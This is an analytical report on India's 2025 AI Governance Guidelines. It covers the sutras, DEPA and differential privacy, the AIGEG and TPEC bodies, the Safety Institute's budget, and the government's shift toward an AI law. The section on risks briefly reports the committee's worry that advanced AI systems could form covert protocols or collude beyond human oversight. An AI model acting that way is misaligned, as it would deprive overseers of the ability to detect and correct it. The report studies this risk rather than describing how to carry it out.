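# India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines and the policy roles they create

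## What do the Guidelines say, and what is a techno-legal approach?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are a policy document on how India should govern artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025. They contain principles, recommendations to government, and advice for companies and regulators. None of these has legal force unless a ministry, a regulator or Parliament acts on it.

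India has no single AI regulator. MeitY is the lead ministry and runs the IndiaAI Mission, which began in 2024 and funds computing, data, models, skills and safety work. Other ministries handle AI within their own fields, such as AI diplomacy at the Ministry of External Affairs. Sectoral regulators each write and enforce rules for one industry, such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banking and the Securities and Exchange Board of India for the stock market. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, and the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) advise but do not regulate. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, which draws on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) also expected the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat to have great influence, because both can act across agencies.

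### From the 2023 advisory group to the final text

Before the Guidelines, the government's AI policy shifted back and forth. In April 2023 the government told Parliament it was not considering a law on AI. In March 2024 it issued an advisory directing companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models, then replaced the advisory after sharp criticism. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that the permission rule resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's idea.

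In a slower, parallel process, the government set up an advisory group under the PSA in 2023. A subcommittee on AI governance, which dates from 9 November that year according to the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, wrote a draft report. MeitY published the draft on 6 January 2025 and, according to IndiaAI, the Mission's website, closed the consultation on 27 February. The consultation drew more than 2,500 submissions, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a new committee, chaired by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, to review them and write the final text. That text is *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues.

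The final text has a different emphasis from the draft. Sridhar's *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* (2025) noted that the subcommittee had repeatedly made minimising harm the "core focus" of regulation and had built on the OECD's AI principles. The draft's eight principles included "do no harm" and privacy by name (Independent Directors Databank, 2025), but the names of the final seven include neither. The PSA, Ajay Kumar Sood, still told the launch audience that the spirit of the framework was "Do No Harm" (News On AIR, *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

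### The seven sutras

The committee calls its principles "sutras" and took them from banking. The RBI had set up a committee on AI in finance in December 2024, known as FREE-AI, and published its report on 13 August 2025. The Reserve Bank of India lists the same seven names in the same order:

- Trust is the Foundation
- People First
- Innovation over Restraint
- Fairness and Equity
- Accountability
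- Understandable by Design
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

The lawyer Rahul Matthan sat on both committees, which may help explain the borrowing. In *Free-AI*, Matthan (2025) described the RBI framework as not focused solely on risk. Earlier that year, Matthan had objected on the blog Ex Machina that the January draft relied on principles from the Global North that could stifle innovation.

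Innovation over Restraint is narrower than its title suggests. The committee wrote that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint," and the Press Information Bureau's official explainer, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), keeps that sentence unchanged. Read literally, it is a tie-breaker. Suppose a regulator must choose between letting a bank try a lending model under supervision and holding the model back for more study. If the likely harms and benefits are about even, the regulator should let the bank try the model. If there is reason to think the model will turn away creditworthy borrowers from one community, other things are not equal and the tie-breaker does not apply.

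The committee offers no method for deciding when other things are equal, and with a new technology nobody may know. A regulator who treats missing evidence of harm as evidence of safety would favour deployment much more strongly than the sentence supports. The committee's practical advice also leans towards deployment. The committee tells regulators to prioritise real and present harms, along with threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they find them necessary. The March 2024 permission rule would have been hard to justify under that standard.

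The Guidelines are non-binding, so they cannot themselves restrict the deployment of high-risk AI systems. Any restriction has to come from the powers that sectoral regulators already hold. The government's press office, the Press Information Bureau (2025), therefore overstated their effect in December 2025 when it said that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", though it confirmed in the same statement that enforcement stays with the sectoral regulators.

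### Existing law first

The committee wants India to regulate the uses of AI through the regulators of each field, rather than regulate the underlying technology. It argues that existing statutes already cover many of the harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the criminal code. The Consumer Protection Act covers companies that exaggerate what their AI products can do. The committee therefore saw no need for a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks".

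The people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in 2024 largely shared this view. None of the industry representatives wanted a standalone AI law, and most of the civil society interviewees agreed that India should not adopt a comprehensive one yet. But existing law was incomplete in places. The committee relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act to cover the use of personal data in training. Parliament had passed that Act in August 2023, but its rules were still pending and it was not in force when the committee wrote.

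The committee also found gaps in existing law. Models that read medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus, so it wants a review of the law against prenatal sex selection. The larger gap is in the IT Act, which shields "intermediaries" from liability for other people's unlawful content as long as they do not initiate a transmission, choose who receives it or modify it. Chatbots and image generators produce content themselves, so the committee thinks the shield would not cover many such systems. It recommends amending the Act to clarify how the different parties involved are classified.

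On liability more broadly, the committee favours a graded system based on the function a party performed, the level of risk it could anticipate and the diligence it showed. The committee gives no scale or formula. As a hypothetical example, a hospital that used a diagnostic tool as instructed and checked its results would carry less responsibility than one that ignored warnings, and the tool's developer would be responsible for different failures from either hospital. The committee also mentions the RBI committee's call for tolerance towards first-time or one-off errors in finance, and adds that the rule of law is paramount.

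The committee would start with voluntary measures, such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification, for everything that current law does not require. It would reward firms that adopt them with access to regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials with some legal protection), public certification and technical help. Regulators could later make some of these measures mandatory. Tech Policy Press' *India's New AI Governance Plan Is Much Ado About Nothing* quotes S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, describing this as a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". Sridhar had already objected to this feature of the draft because a firm that answers only to its own commitments can do the bare minimum and hide the rest of its conduct. The committee's reply, in effect, is to rely on transparency reports, peer monitoring and parliamentary hearings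 to put pressure on firms. How much pressure these create depends on whether firms publish information that reflects badly on them.

### The techno-legal approach

A techno-legal approach builds a legal requirement into a system's design, so that the system will not run unless the requirement is met. For example, software can withhold personal data from a company until the software has verified consent, whereas under an ordinary privacy rule the company can be punished only after someone discovers that it used the data without consent. The approach is a natural fit for India because of its digital public infrastructure, the shared state-backed systems such as Aadhaar for identity and UPI for payments, where one design decision affects hundreds of millions of people.

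The committee's worked example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA). NITI Aayog's 2020 discussion draft, *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture*, credits the initiative to iSPIRT, a volunteer technology group. An iSPIRT co-founder later sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines, so one of its members had an interest in the example.

DEPA was first used in finance, from 2021. For example, when a lender wants to see six months of a loan applicant's bank transactions, a licensed go-between called an account aggregator asks the applicant for permission. The aggregator stores that permission as a consent token, a digital record of which data may go to whom, for what purpose and for how long. The bank's system releases the data only with a valid token.

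Training an AI model breaks this arrangement. iSPIRT's *DEPA-Training* explains that a model learns from millions of records, that asking for consent at that scale is impractical, and that a trained model can memorise personal details and reveal them later. "DEPA for AI Training" therefore moves most of the work from individual consent to other controls. Take several hospitals that want to train a tumour-detection model together:

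1. The hospitals and the model's developer sign an electronic contract, written so that software can enforce it, which fixes the permitted purpose, the privacy conditions and any payment.
2. Each hospital encrypts its data and uploads them to a "confidential clean room", an isolated computing environment that can prove cryptographically that nobody has tampered with it. Decryption happens only inside, after automatic checks against the contract.
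3. The model trains inside the clean room under differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated random noise so that no one patient's record has much effect on the result.
4. The trained model and its logs leave the clean room. The raw data never do.

Differential privacy has an exact definition. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's records. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

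P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn from the finished model about whether a given person was in the data. With ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, including a person can make any result at most about 10.5 per cent more likely. Each training step uses up part of a fixed "privacy budget", and training stops when it runs out. This is a clear example of the techno-legal approach, because software enforces a legal aim, protecting individuals from exposure, through a numerical limit.

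The committee acknowledges that privacy techniques can lower a model's performance on some benchmarks because they add noise. It also acknowledges that the architecture has only a limited role after training. The clean room controls what goes into a model, but a model trained on lawfully obtained records can still misdiagnose patients or be used for a purpose nobody foresaw. The committee therefore wants algorithmic audits, transparency frameworks and sector-specific rules alongside the architecture.

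The committee observes that techno-legal measures work best when someone has already tested them. Account aggregators are a working system, but iSPIRT's *DEPA for Training* describes the reference software for the training version as an unfinished demonstration that should not be used in production.

Even people close to the Guidelines disagree about how far the approach can go. In January 2025 Matthan doubted that technical tools could establish chains of liability between the many parties behind an AI system. iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* argues that India has too few judges and auditors to police AI for 1.4 billion people in any other way, and that policy can become code as long as its rules are unambiguous and computable. That condition is restrictive. A rule such as "Release these records only to this lender until March" meets it, but "Take reasonable care" does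 not, and graded liability depends on that kind of judgement. The iSPIRT volunteers also acknowledge that current technology may be unable to guarantee in advance that an AI system uses data only for the agreed purpose, and they hope to detect violations afterwards instead.

The Centre for Internet & Society had more practical concerns about the January draft. It questioned whether central and state governments have the capacity to run such systems, and what would happen to people without internet access. It pointed to a blockchain land registry in Andhra Pradesh that had some success but also weakened local institutions and excluded marginalised people. The PSA's office still went ahead, publishing a white paper in January 2026 that extends technical controls across the whole life of an AI system, according to DSCI (2026), *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance*.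 In the same paper, the office cautions that deployment will probably keep outpacing safeguards until these mechanisms work at scale, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*.

### Risks, human control and incidents

The committee sorts AI risks into six categories: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks such as market concentration, loss of control, and national security. It asks for an Indian risk framework based on evidence of actual harm, with special attention to children and to women, who are harmed most by sexual deepfakes. A year earlier, Mohanty and Sahu had listed thirteen risks, including superintelligence as a separate entry. The Guidelines have no such category, though the committee warns that advanced systems might create covert protocols or collaborate in ways that lead to a "disruptive loss of control".

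The committee's main remedy is human oversight at critical decision points, so that a person can review or override an output before it does damage. Where machines act too fast for that, as in high-speed trading, it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks and built-in limits, with audit trails and regular testing in critical sectors. These are sensible engineering controls for systems that fail visibly. But a circuit breaker trips only when a measured quantity passes a set limit, so it offers little protection against the covert coordination the committee describes, which is hard to notice at all. The committee also does not propose requiring developers of the most capable models to submit them for testing before release.

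The Guidelines give more detail about a national database of AI incidents, meaning events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Regulators and other authorised bodies would keep local databases in a common format, and a central system would query them. Organisations could report in confidence and without the threat of penalties, because the purpose is to learn what goes wrong. India already runs a much stricter scheme for cybersecurity, under which organisations must report incidents to the national response team, CERT-In, within six hours. Without the threat of penalties, organisations may report incidents they would otherwise conceal, but a firm that wants to hide an incident has no reason to report it. Commenting on the draft version, the Centre for Internet & Society added that a database records harm only after it has happened, and that public bodies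 that buy AI systems may not understand them well enough to report usefully. It asked for researchers and civil society to have access to the database.

### The action plan

The committee arranges its proposals in three stages.

| Stage | Main actions |
|---|---|
| Short term | Create the coordinating group and its expert committee; develop risk frameworks; study legal gaps and suggest amendments; develop liability rules; adopt voluntary frameworks; publish a single circular of applicable rules; prepare the incident database |
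| Medium term | Publish common standards; put the incident database into operation; amend laws where needed; pilot sandboxes in high-risk fields; integrate AI with digital public infrastructure |
| Long term | Review the framework continuously; adopt new laws for emerging risks and capabilities; expand AI diplomacy; plan for future scenarios |

The plan gives no dates for its stages and does not name a body responsible for each action. It puts the coordinating institutions first, since most of the other work needs someone in charge, and leaves new laws until last.

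## Which bodies were proposed, and what was set up?

MeitY carried out the first items of the action plan on 13 April 2026, five months after it released the Guidelines, by issuing two orders. One created the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), a coordinating group of ministers and senior officials, and the other created a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to advise the AIGEG. The IndiaAI Safety Institute (AISI) already existed when Ravindran's committee drafted the Guidelines, so the committee only asked the government to fund it properly and give it more to do.

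### The coordinating group

The drafting committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group (AIGG), chaired by the PSA, because several authorities can have jurisdiction over the same AI system and none of them is in charge of the others. If a bank's chatbot leaks a customer's details, for example, the RBI and the Data Protection Board might both have an interest and could give the bank conflicting instructions.

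MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026) created a group with ten seats. The table compares these seats with the membership that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* described as illustrative.

| | AIGG (proposal, November 2025) | AIGEG (order, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister for Electronics and IT |
| Vice-chair | None | Minister of State for Electronics and IT |
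| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | The secretaries of MeitY (as convener), Telecommunications, Economic Affairs, and Science and Technology |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, Office of the PSA | Chief executive of NITI Aayog, PSA, Chief Economic Adviser |
| National security | No separate seat | A representative of the National Security Council Secretariat |
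| Regulators | Telecoms regulator, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board, and sectoral bodies such as the RBI, the securities board, the medical research council and the university regulator | None |

Having a minister as chair gives the group more political weight than the PSA could have given it. The PSA doesn't run a ministry, so a PSA-led group might have struggled to settle a dispute between two ministries. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, can take such a dispute to the cabinet. He is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting, as Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* noted. But his leadership makes the group less independent of MeitY, which has the IndiaAI Mission to promote. MeitY's two ministers and its top civil servant hold three of the ten seats, as chair, vice-chair and convener. The drafting committee would have put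 someone from outside the ministry in charge.

The regulators' absence from the AIGEG is a bigger change. The Guidelines leave enforcement to them, and the order makes the AIGEG responsible for coordinating policy across them. Some have a parent ministry with a seat. The Department of Economic Affairs belongs to the finance ministry, the telecoms department can relay the telecoms regulator's concerns, and MeitY is responsible for the Data Protection Board. The ministries responsible for health, universities and competition policy have no seat, so the AIGEG could discuss diagnostic AI without a health official present.

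There is a reasonable case for leaving regulators out of the AIGEG. The drafting committee asked for a small group, but including all seven regulators it named as possible members would have made the group large. Regulators such as the RBI may also prefer some distance from a body chaired by a minister, and nothing in the order prevents the AIGEG from inviting them to meetings. However, an invited regulator speaks when the chair asks and, unlike a member, cannot expect to be present when the group makes decisions.

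The home and foreign ministries have no seats either. The security secretariat's seat partly makes up for the absence of the home ministry, which oversees policing and cybercrime. Mohanty and Sahu had expected both the secretariat and the Prime Minister's Office to matter, but the Prime Minister's Office is not a member. The foreign ministry's absence is harder to explain, because the Guidelines make that ministry responsible for AI diplomacy and the AIGEG is to develop "India's position and strategy on AI governance" under the order.

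### What the AIGEG can do

The order contains nine terms of reference. Six come almost word for word from the AIGG proposal:

- coordinate policy across ministries, departments and regulators
- review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines so that firms answer for breaches of local law
- oversee national initiatives on AI governance
- promote responsible innovation and deployment in key sectors
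- study emerging risks, regulatory gaps and the need to amend laws
- develop and oversee India's position and strategy

The other three are new, and they explain the word "Economic" in the name. The AIGEG must assess in advance how AI will affect the labour market and prepare transition plans. It must draw up a ten-year roadmap for deploying AI, covering which jobs AI will affect, where those jobs are and how far AI will replace workers or assist them. It must also sort uses of AI into categories such as "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". According to Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, the labour mandate responds to the government's Economic Survey, which called for an authority that could align AI deployment with "labour realities and social stability priorities".

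The drafting committee wanted India to classify AI by the harm it might do. The AIGEG is to classify it by readiness, judged by the available data, skills and legal frameworks and by the workforce's capacity to adjust. The two methods can produce opposite results. For example, software that answers routine calls for an insurance company may pose little danger to customers, yet the AIGEG could defer it because it would displace thousands of workers in one city. A tool that screens chest X-rays in districts without radiologists would displace almost nobody and might be classified as "deploy" immediately, although a missed tumour is far worse than a badly handled call. The AIGEG can study risks under a separate term of reference, but the order does not make the severity of harm a test for deployment.

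The order also attaches no consequence to the labels. A company that launched a "defer" product would break no rule unless a regulator or ministry had made one. MeitY created the AIGEG by office memorandum, an administrative instruction, with its minister's approval and without legislation from Parliament. The order gives the group no power to fine a company, license a model or overrule a regulator. Its influence will depend on its members, who can take its conclusions back to departments that have legal powers and money.

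*Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, described the AIGEG as India's first formal top-level body for coordinating AI policy across government, with a "rather broad" mandate. Two weeks after the order, officials told Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, that they expected it to begin by pressing for a legal framework for AI companies and directing most of the available funding to a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education. They wanted measurable outcomes within 12 to 18 months, which means 2027 at the earliest. They also planned consultations to identify the jobs that AI would affect, followed by retraining.

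These were expectations, and there is little evidence yet of what the group has done. No news report of an AIGEG meeting had appeared by early December 2026. The group may have met in private, since the order does not require it to publish minutes or decisions. The order also sets no minimum number of meetings and no deadline for the roadmap, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the group is active.

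### The expert committee

The TPEC has an advisory role and no decision-making power. Its task is to brief the AIGEG on new AI capabilities, risks, regulatory gaps, other countries' responses and what India should seek in its AI diplomacy. News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026) reported that MeitY divides the work so that the AIGEG sets strategy and coordinates policy, while the TPEC advises on technical and policy questions.

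The Guidelines describe the expertise the TPEC should have but don't name any members. The seats listed in MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) only partly match that description.

| Expertise in the proposal | Matching seat in the order |
|---|---|
| Research in frontier technologies | Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras; Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar |
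| Engineering, machine learning, data science | The same two professors |
| Law and public policy | None |
| Public administration | Secretary of MeitY, as chair |
| National security, including law enforcement | None |

Industry bodies fill the other three of the six seats. NASSCOM represents software and IT services companies, the Data Security Council of India (DSCI) is a data protection and cybersecurity body that NASSCOM set up, and MAIT represents hardware manufacturers. The order does not name their representatives, so one of them could be a lawyer or a security specialist, but that person would still represent an industry association.

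The gap in legal expertise is likely to matter soon, because the Guidelines left several legal questions open. One is whether the IT Act should shield the makers of generative AI from liability for what their systems produce. NASSCOM's members have a direct financial interest in the answer. They are also worth consulting because they know how a rule would work inside a software company. But no seat is reserved for an independent lawyer who could test their arguments, or for anyone who represents people harmed by AI. The drafting committee was broader, since it included a lawyer, Matthan.

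Without a security specialist, the TPEC may have trouble judging some of the emerging capabilities it must report on. For example, a new model might be unusually good at finding flaws in software that runs power grids. Two computer scientists could assess the model, but they might not know which Indian grids run that software or who has been trying to break into them. The security secretariat's representative on the AIGEG could supply that knowledge later, but only if the TPEC had recognised the problem and raised it.

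The AIGEG has a large new mandate on jobs, but the TPEC's terms of reference do not mention labour. They closely follow the wording of the Guidelines, even referring to the "AI Governance Group". The expert committee therefore has no instruction to study jobs, and it also has no labour economist or trade union among its members. The Chief Economic Adviser's seat on the AIGEG fills some of that gap.

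In Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)*, MeitY calls the TPEC a "standing" body, so it should outlast any single project. The order does not specify how long members serve or whether the TPEC must publish its advice. If the advice stays confidential, outsiders will be unable to check whether the balance of seats affects the advice.

### The AI Safety Institute

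Under the Guidelines, the AISI should test AI systems for risks and draft standards, along with the metrics and testing methods needed to apply them. It should forecast AI's effects on privacy, online safety, employment and competition, and train people in AI safety. It should also represent India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which governments' safety bodies cooperate. The drafting committee also wanted it to give the coordinating group and the TPEC risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on whether companies were complying. Neither of the April orders mentions the AISI or gives it a seat, so whether this information reaches the two bodies depends on MeitY, which oversees the institute and convenes the AIGEG.

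The AISI has no enforcement power. While the government was still planning the institute, Derek O'Brien, a member of Parliament's upper house, asked whether it would serve "as an advisor and not a regulator" (MeitY, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Every function the Guidelines list for it is research, advice, training or representation, so in substance it is an advisor. If the AISI found that a lending model was biased, it could report this to the RBI, which could act against the banks using the model. The AISI could not order the developer to fix the model. It can test models that anyone can download or use, but it needs the developer's consent to examine one before release.

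The institute works as a hub for partner institutions, each of which sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" under IndiaAI's call for partners. The institute allocates work among the cells and can reallocate it as needs change. One university's cell might test speech recognition on regional dialects while another develops ways to detect forged video. This is a cheap way to start, because the universities already have researchers and laboratories, and it suits a country with so many languages. It is less suited to urgent, secret work, such as testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities. That work needs a permanent team with secure facilities, and researchers in a cell may have teaching and other projects. The IndiaAI Mission also recruits staff for the institute directly.

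Funding is a more immediate constraint. The AISI belongs to the Mission's "Safe & Trusted AI" pillar. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) reproduces the Mission's budget, which gives the pillar ₹20.46 crore over five years (a crore is ten million), or roughly $2.5 million at 2024 exchange rates. That is about 0.2 per cent of the Mission's ₹10,371.92 crore. Computing capacity receives ₹4,563.36 crore, and overheads and contingencies receive ₹102.69 crore, five times the safety budget. The budget has no separate line for the AISI, which must share the pillar's money with research grants. The cabinet approved the total in March 2024, before the institute existed, and the government may have added money since. If it has not, the budget is far too small for the functions the Guidelines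 list.

The pillar's most visible output is its set of Responsible AI projects. SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of a July 2026 government release, gives their number as 13. The summary wrongly credits the pillar with the whole Mission's budget, but its project count agrees with official announcements. The Mission chose eight projects in a first round. It then opened a second round in December 2024, received more than 400 proposals and selected five, according to the Press Information Bureau in October 2025. All 13 projects therefore appear to predate the Guidelines. Even if they used the pillar's entire budget, leaving nothing for the institute, they would average less than ₹1.6 crore each.

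SuperKalam names several of them:

- Saakshya, which detects deepfakes, and AI Vishleshak, which detects forged audio and video.
- A project at NIT Raipur on responsible algorithms for healthcare.
- A project at IIT Delhi on federated learning. Each hospital or bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which a central server combines. The raw records never move, although the changes can still reveal something about them unless the designers add further protection.
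- A project at IIT Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model without the expense of training it again. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had never seen that information, and this is hard to verify.

Federated learning and unlearning are relevant to the techno-legal approach. Federated learning is an alternative to the clean room in DEPA, because it sends the model to where the data is held, so the data does not have to move. Unlearning could help when a person withdraws consent after training has finished, which DEPA's controls on incoming data do not cover.

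Most of this was still research in 2026. In March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development. The named projects deal with familiar harms, such as forgery, bias and loss of privacy. None addresses covert coordination between AI systems or loss of control, both of which the drafting committee listed among the risks.

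## Is India still relying on existing law, or moving to an AI law?

In early December 2026, India was still relying on existing law. The government had said that it wanted an AI-specific law and would start drafting one, but it had published neither a bill nor the consultation paper that is supposed to come first. Its position had changed a great deal since November 2025, when Ravindran's committee saw no need for a separate law "given the current assessment of risks".

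### The case for waiting

The committee's argument against a new AI law was largely about timing. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were already showing abilities that the committee thought might require rethinking governance. A law written around the chatbots of 2025 could have become outdated, and Parliament is slow to amend laws. Voluntary measures are easier to revise. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* add that these measures can supply evidence for binding rules later, because regulators will have seen which safeguards work.

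The committee also wanted to avoid "burdensome regulations during the nascent stage of ecosystem development". A start-up that builds a voice assistant for farmers probably has no compliance department, so a demanding law could favour large foreign developers that already have one. Vaishnaw made a similar case in Outlook Business' *India Bets on Innovation Over Regulation in AI*, contrasting India with Europe and saying that "whenever there is a trade-off, we consciously tilt towards innovation".

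An AI law would also need regulators who can enforce it. The European Union's AI law sorts systems by risk, forbids some practices and requires documentation for high-risk systems, according to The Federal's *Indias AI governance guidelines* (2026). Someone has to read and understand that documentation, but the committee acknowledged that Indian regulators have limited capacity and that officials often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate the AI systems they buy.

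### The case against

Sridhar objected to the January 2025 draft on the grounds that a firm bound only by its own promises can do the bare minimum, and the objection applies equally to the final text. The committee answered that voluntary compliance is a first step and that binding enforcement may have to follow. It suggested that MeitY could publish a compliance schedule within nine to twelve months. This is reasonable if somebody decides when the first step is over, but the committee's wording is vague and says that some measures may become mandatory "as the industry matures". When the twelve months ended in November 2026, Vaishnaw was already calling for a law.

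Limited capacity also weakens the committee's case for relying on existing law, because the same overstretched regulators have to enforce existing statutes, and the committee itself asked for "timely and consistent enforcement". Limited capacity is a good reason to avoid an elaborate law, but a weaker reason to avoid a short one that settles who is liable for what, since that could save regulators and courts some work.

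An exchange in Parliament in 2026 also made the gaps in existing law easier to see. During the monsoon session, the MP Manish Tewari asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and so qualify for the IT Act's liability shield. The IAPP reported that Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, replied that it depends on the service, what the AI system does and which provisions apply. That answer may be legally correct, but a company can't base its plans on it, and the committee had asked for clarity on this point.

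Copyright is in a similar state. The guidelines committee thought the "fair dealing" exception might not cover much commercial AI training, and left the issue to a separate government committee on AI and copyright, which finished one working paper in December 2025 and promised another within two months. It had still not prepared the second in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). On 24 July, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI interim relief against OpenAI. The court provisionally found that fair dealing covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's articles for training. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which the guidelines committee relied on for personal data, takes full effect only on 13 May 2027.

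Indian courts have acted against deepfakes without a new statute, which supports the case for relying on existing law. On 5 August the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove AI-generated material that falsely linked the cabinet minister Nitin Gadkari and his family to impropriety. But the court also asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material unless the victim sued. Most people can't get a case before a High Court as quickly as a cabinet minister can.

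### Binding rules on synthetic media

The government has used binding rules alongside voluntary measures. When it released the Guidelines, it was already consulting on a separate, binding rule to label AI-generated content, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025). MeitY notified the rules on 10 February 2026, and they came into force on 20 February. They amend the IT rules of 2021, so they are part of existing law, and they cover what the government calls "synthetically generated information", such as deepfake video and cloned voices.

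Platforms must use automated tools to check whether content is synthetic and then act on the results (Asianet Newsable, 2026). A platform that knowingly allows synthetic content that breaks the rules risks losing its legal protection (ANI, 2026). For a large company, losing that protection may be a more serious threat than a fine.

How well this works depends on the detectors. Suppose users upload a million videos a day, of which 50,000 are synthetic, and the platform's detector flags 90 per cent of the synthetic videos and 2 per cent of the genuine ones. The platform would catch 45,000 synthetic videos, miss 5,000 and wrongly flag 19,000 genuine ones, so about three in ten of its flags would be errors. The word "knowingly" should protect the platform over the 5,000 it missed. Users whose videos are wrongly flagged are worse off, because the platform risks losing its legal protection for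 letting fakes through but not for flagging too much.

MeitY published more draft amendments on 30 March, and on 21 April it proposed that synthetic content carry a visible label for as long as it is on screen, according to the law firm Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026).

One advantage of existing law is speed, since a ministry can amend rules without a new Act of Parliament. However, rules can't go beyond the Act they are made under. The IT Act gives MeitY strong powers over the platform that hosts a deepfake, but its powers over the company whose model produced the deepfake are less certain, for the reason Prasada gave in his answer.

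### How the government changed its position

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that a single AI law covering all sectors was not needed at that stage. On 30 March 2026, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, chaired by Nishikant Dubey, presented a report on AI. According to Khaitan & Co., the committee recommended that the government explore a comprehensive law to prevent the misuse of AI, and raised concerns about foreign companies training their models on Indian data.

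The April press report that the AIGEG would push for a legal framework was based on what officials expected. The first clear statement from a minister came on 11 June, when Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that "there is a requirement for a new law" because AI had changed the world for which Parliament wrote the IT Act in 2000. According to *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY's own position* (Azdhan, 2026), he was reversing both the ministry's position and his own 2023 reply to Parliament.

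MeitY's S. Krishnan was more tentative. He said on 3 July that existing law had dealt with the initial concerns, but that "we may need to make a new law", and he gave no timeframe (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Six days later, he announced that the government would consult stakeholder groups and begin drafting.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*, 2026). In the same speech, he called safety the most important point and also mentioned deepfakes, skills and leaving nobody behind (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026). On 23 October, he repeated that AI's risks now warranted a law, but by then the paper was due in the "coming weeks"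 (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

The one-month period ended in early November. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. Those concerns also matter for the techno-legal approach, because DEPA's clean rooms depend on encryption.

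MeitY's explanation is plausible, since a paper finished in October might have needed rewriting by December. But AI models will keep advancing, so MeitY could give the same explanation next year. A consultation paper is also the easiest document in the process to revise, because its purpose is to ask questions.

Vaishnaw and Krishnan made their statements on the record, so there is little doubt that the government's position has changed. But they spoke in interviews and at events, and neither has said what the law would require or whom it would bind. The IAPP suggested in July that the government might include AI provisions in its long-planned overhaul of the IT Act, in which case India might never have a separate AI statute.

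EconoTimes noted that Vaishnaw did not say what had prompted the change. Cybersecurity was probably a major reason. In April the finance minister met banks to assess AI-related cyber risks, and on 26 April CERT-In warned that advanced AI tools could find software flaws and carry out complex attacks with little human involvement. Krishnan made his 3 July remarks at a cybersecurity event.

### What regulators did in the meantime

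Several public bodies issued instructions on AI in 2026 under powers they already had.

| Body | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Board of India | Rules on algorithmic trading by retail investors | Binding from 1 April |
| Election Commission | Platforms to act on unlawful AI content within three hours of notice; parties to label synthetic content | Directions issued for the April state elections |
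| CERT-In | Fix critical software flaws within 24 hours | Advice |
| RBI | Banks to submit assessments of their exposure to AI-driven cyberattacks | Directive, due by 30 June |
| RBI | Guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI | Draft for comment, 24 June |

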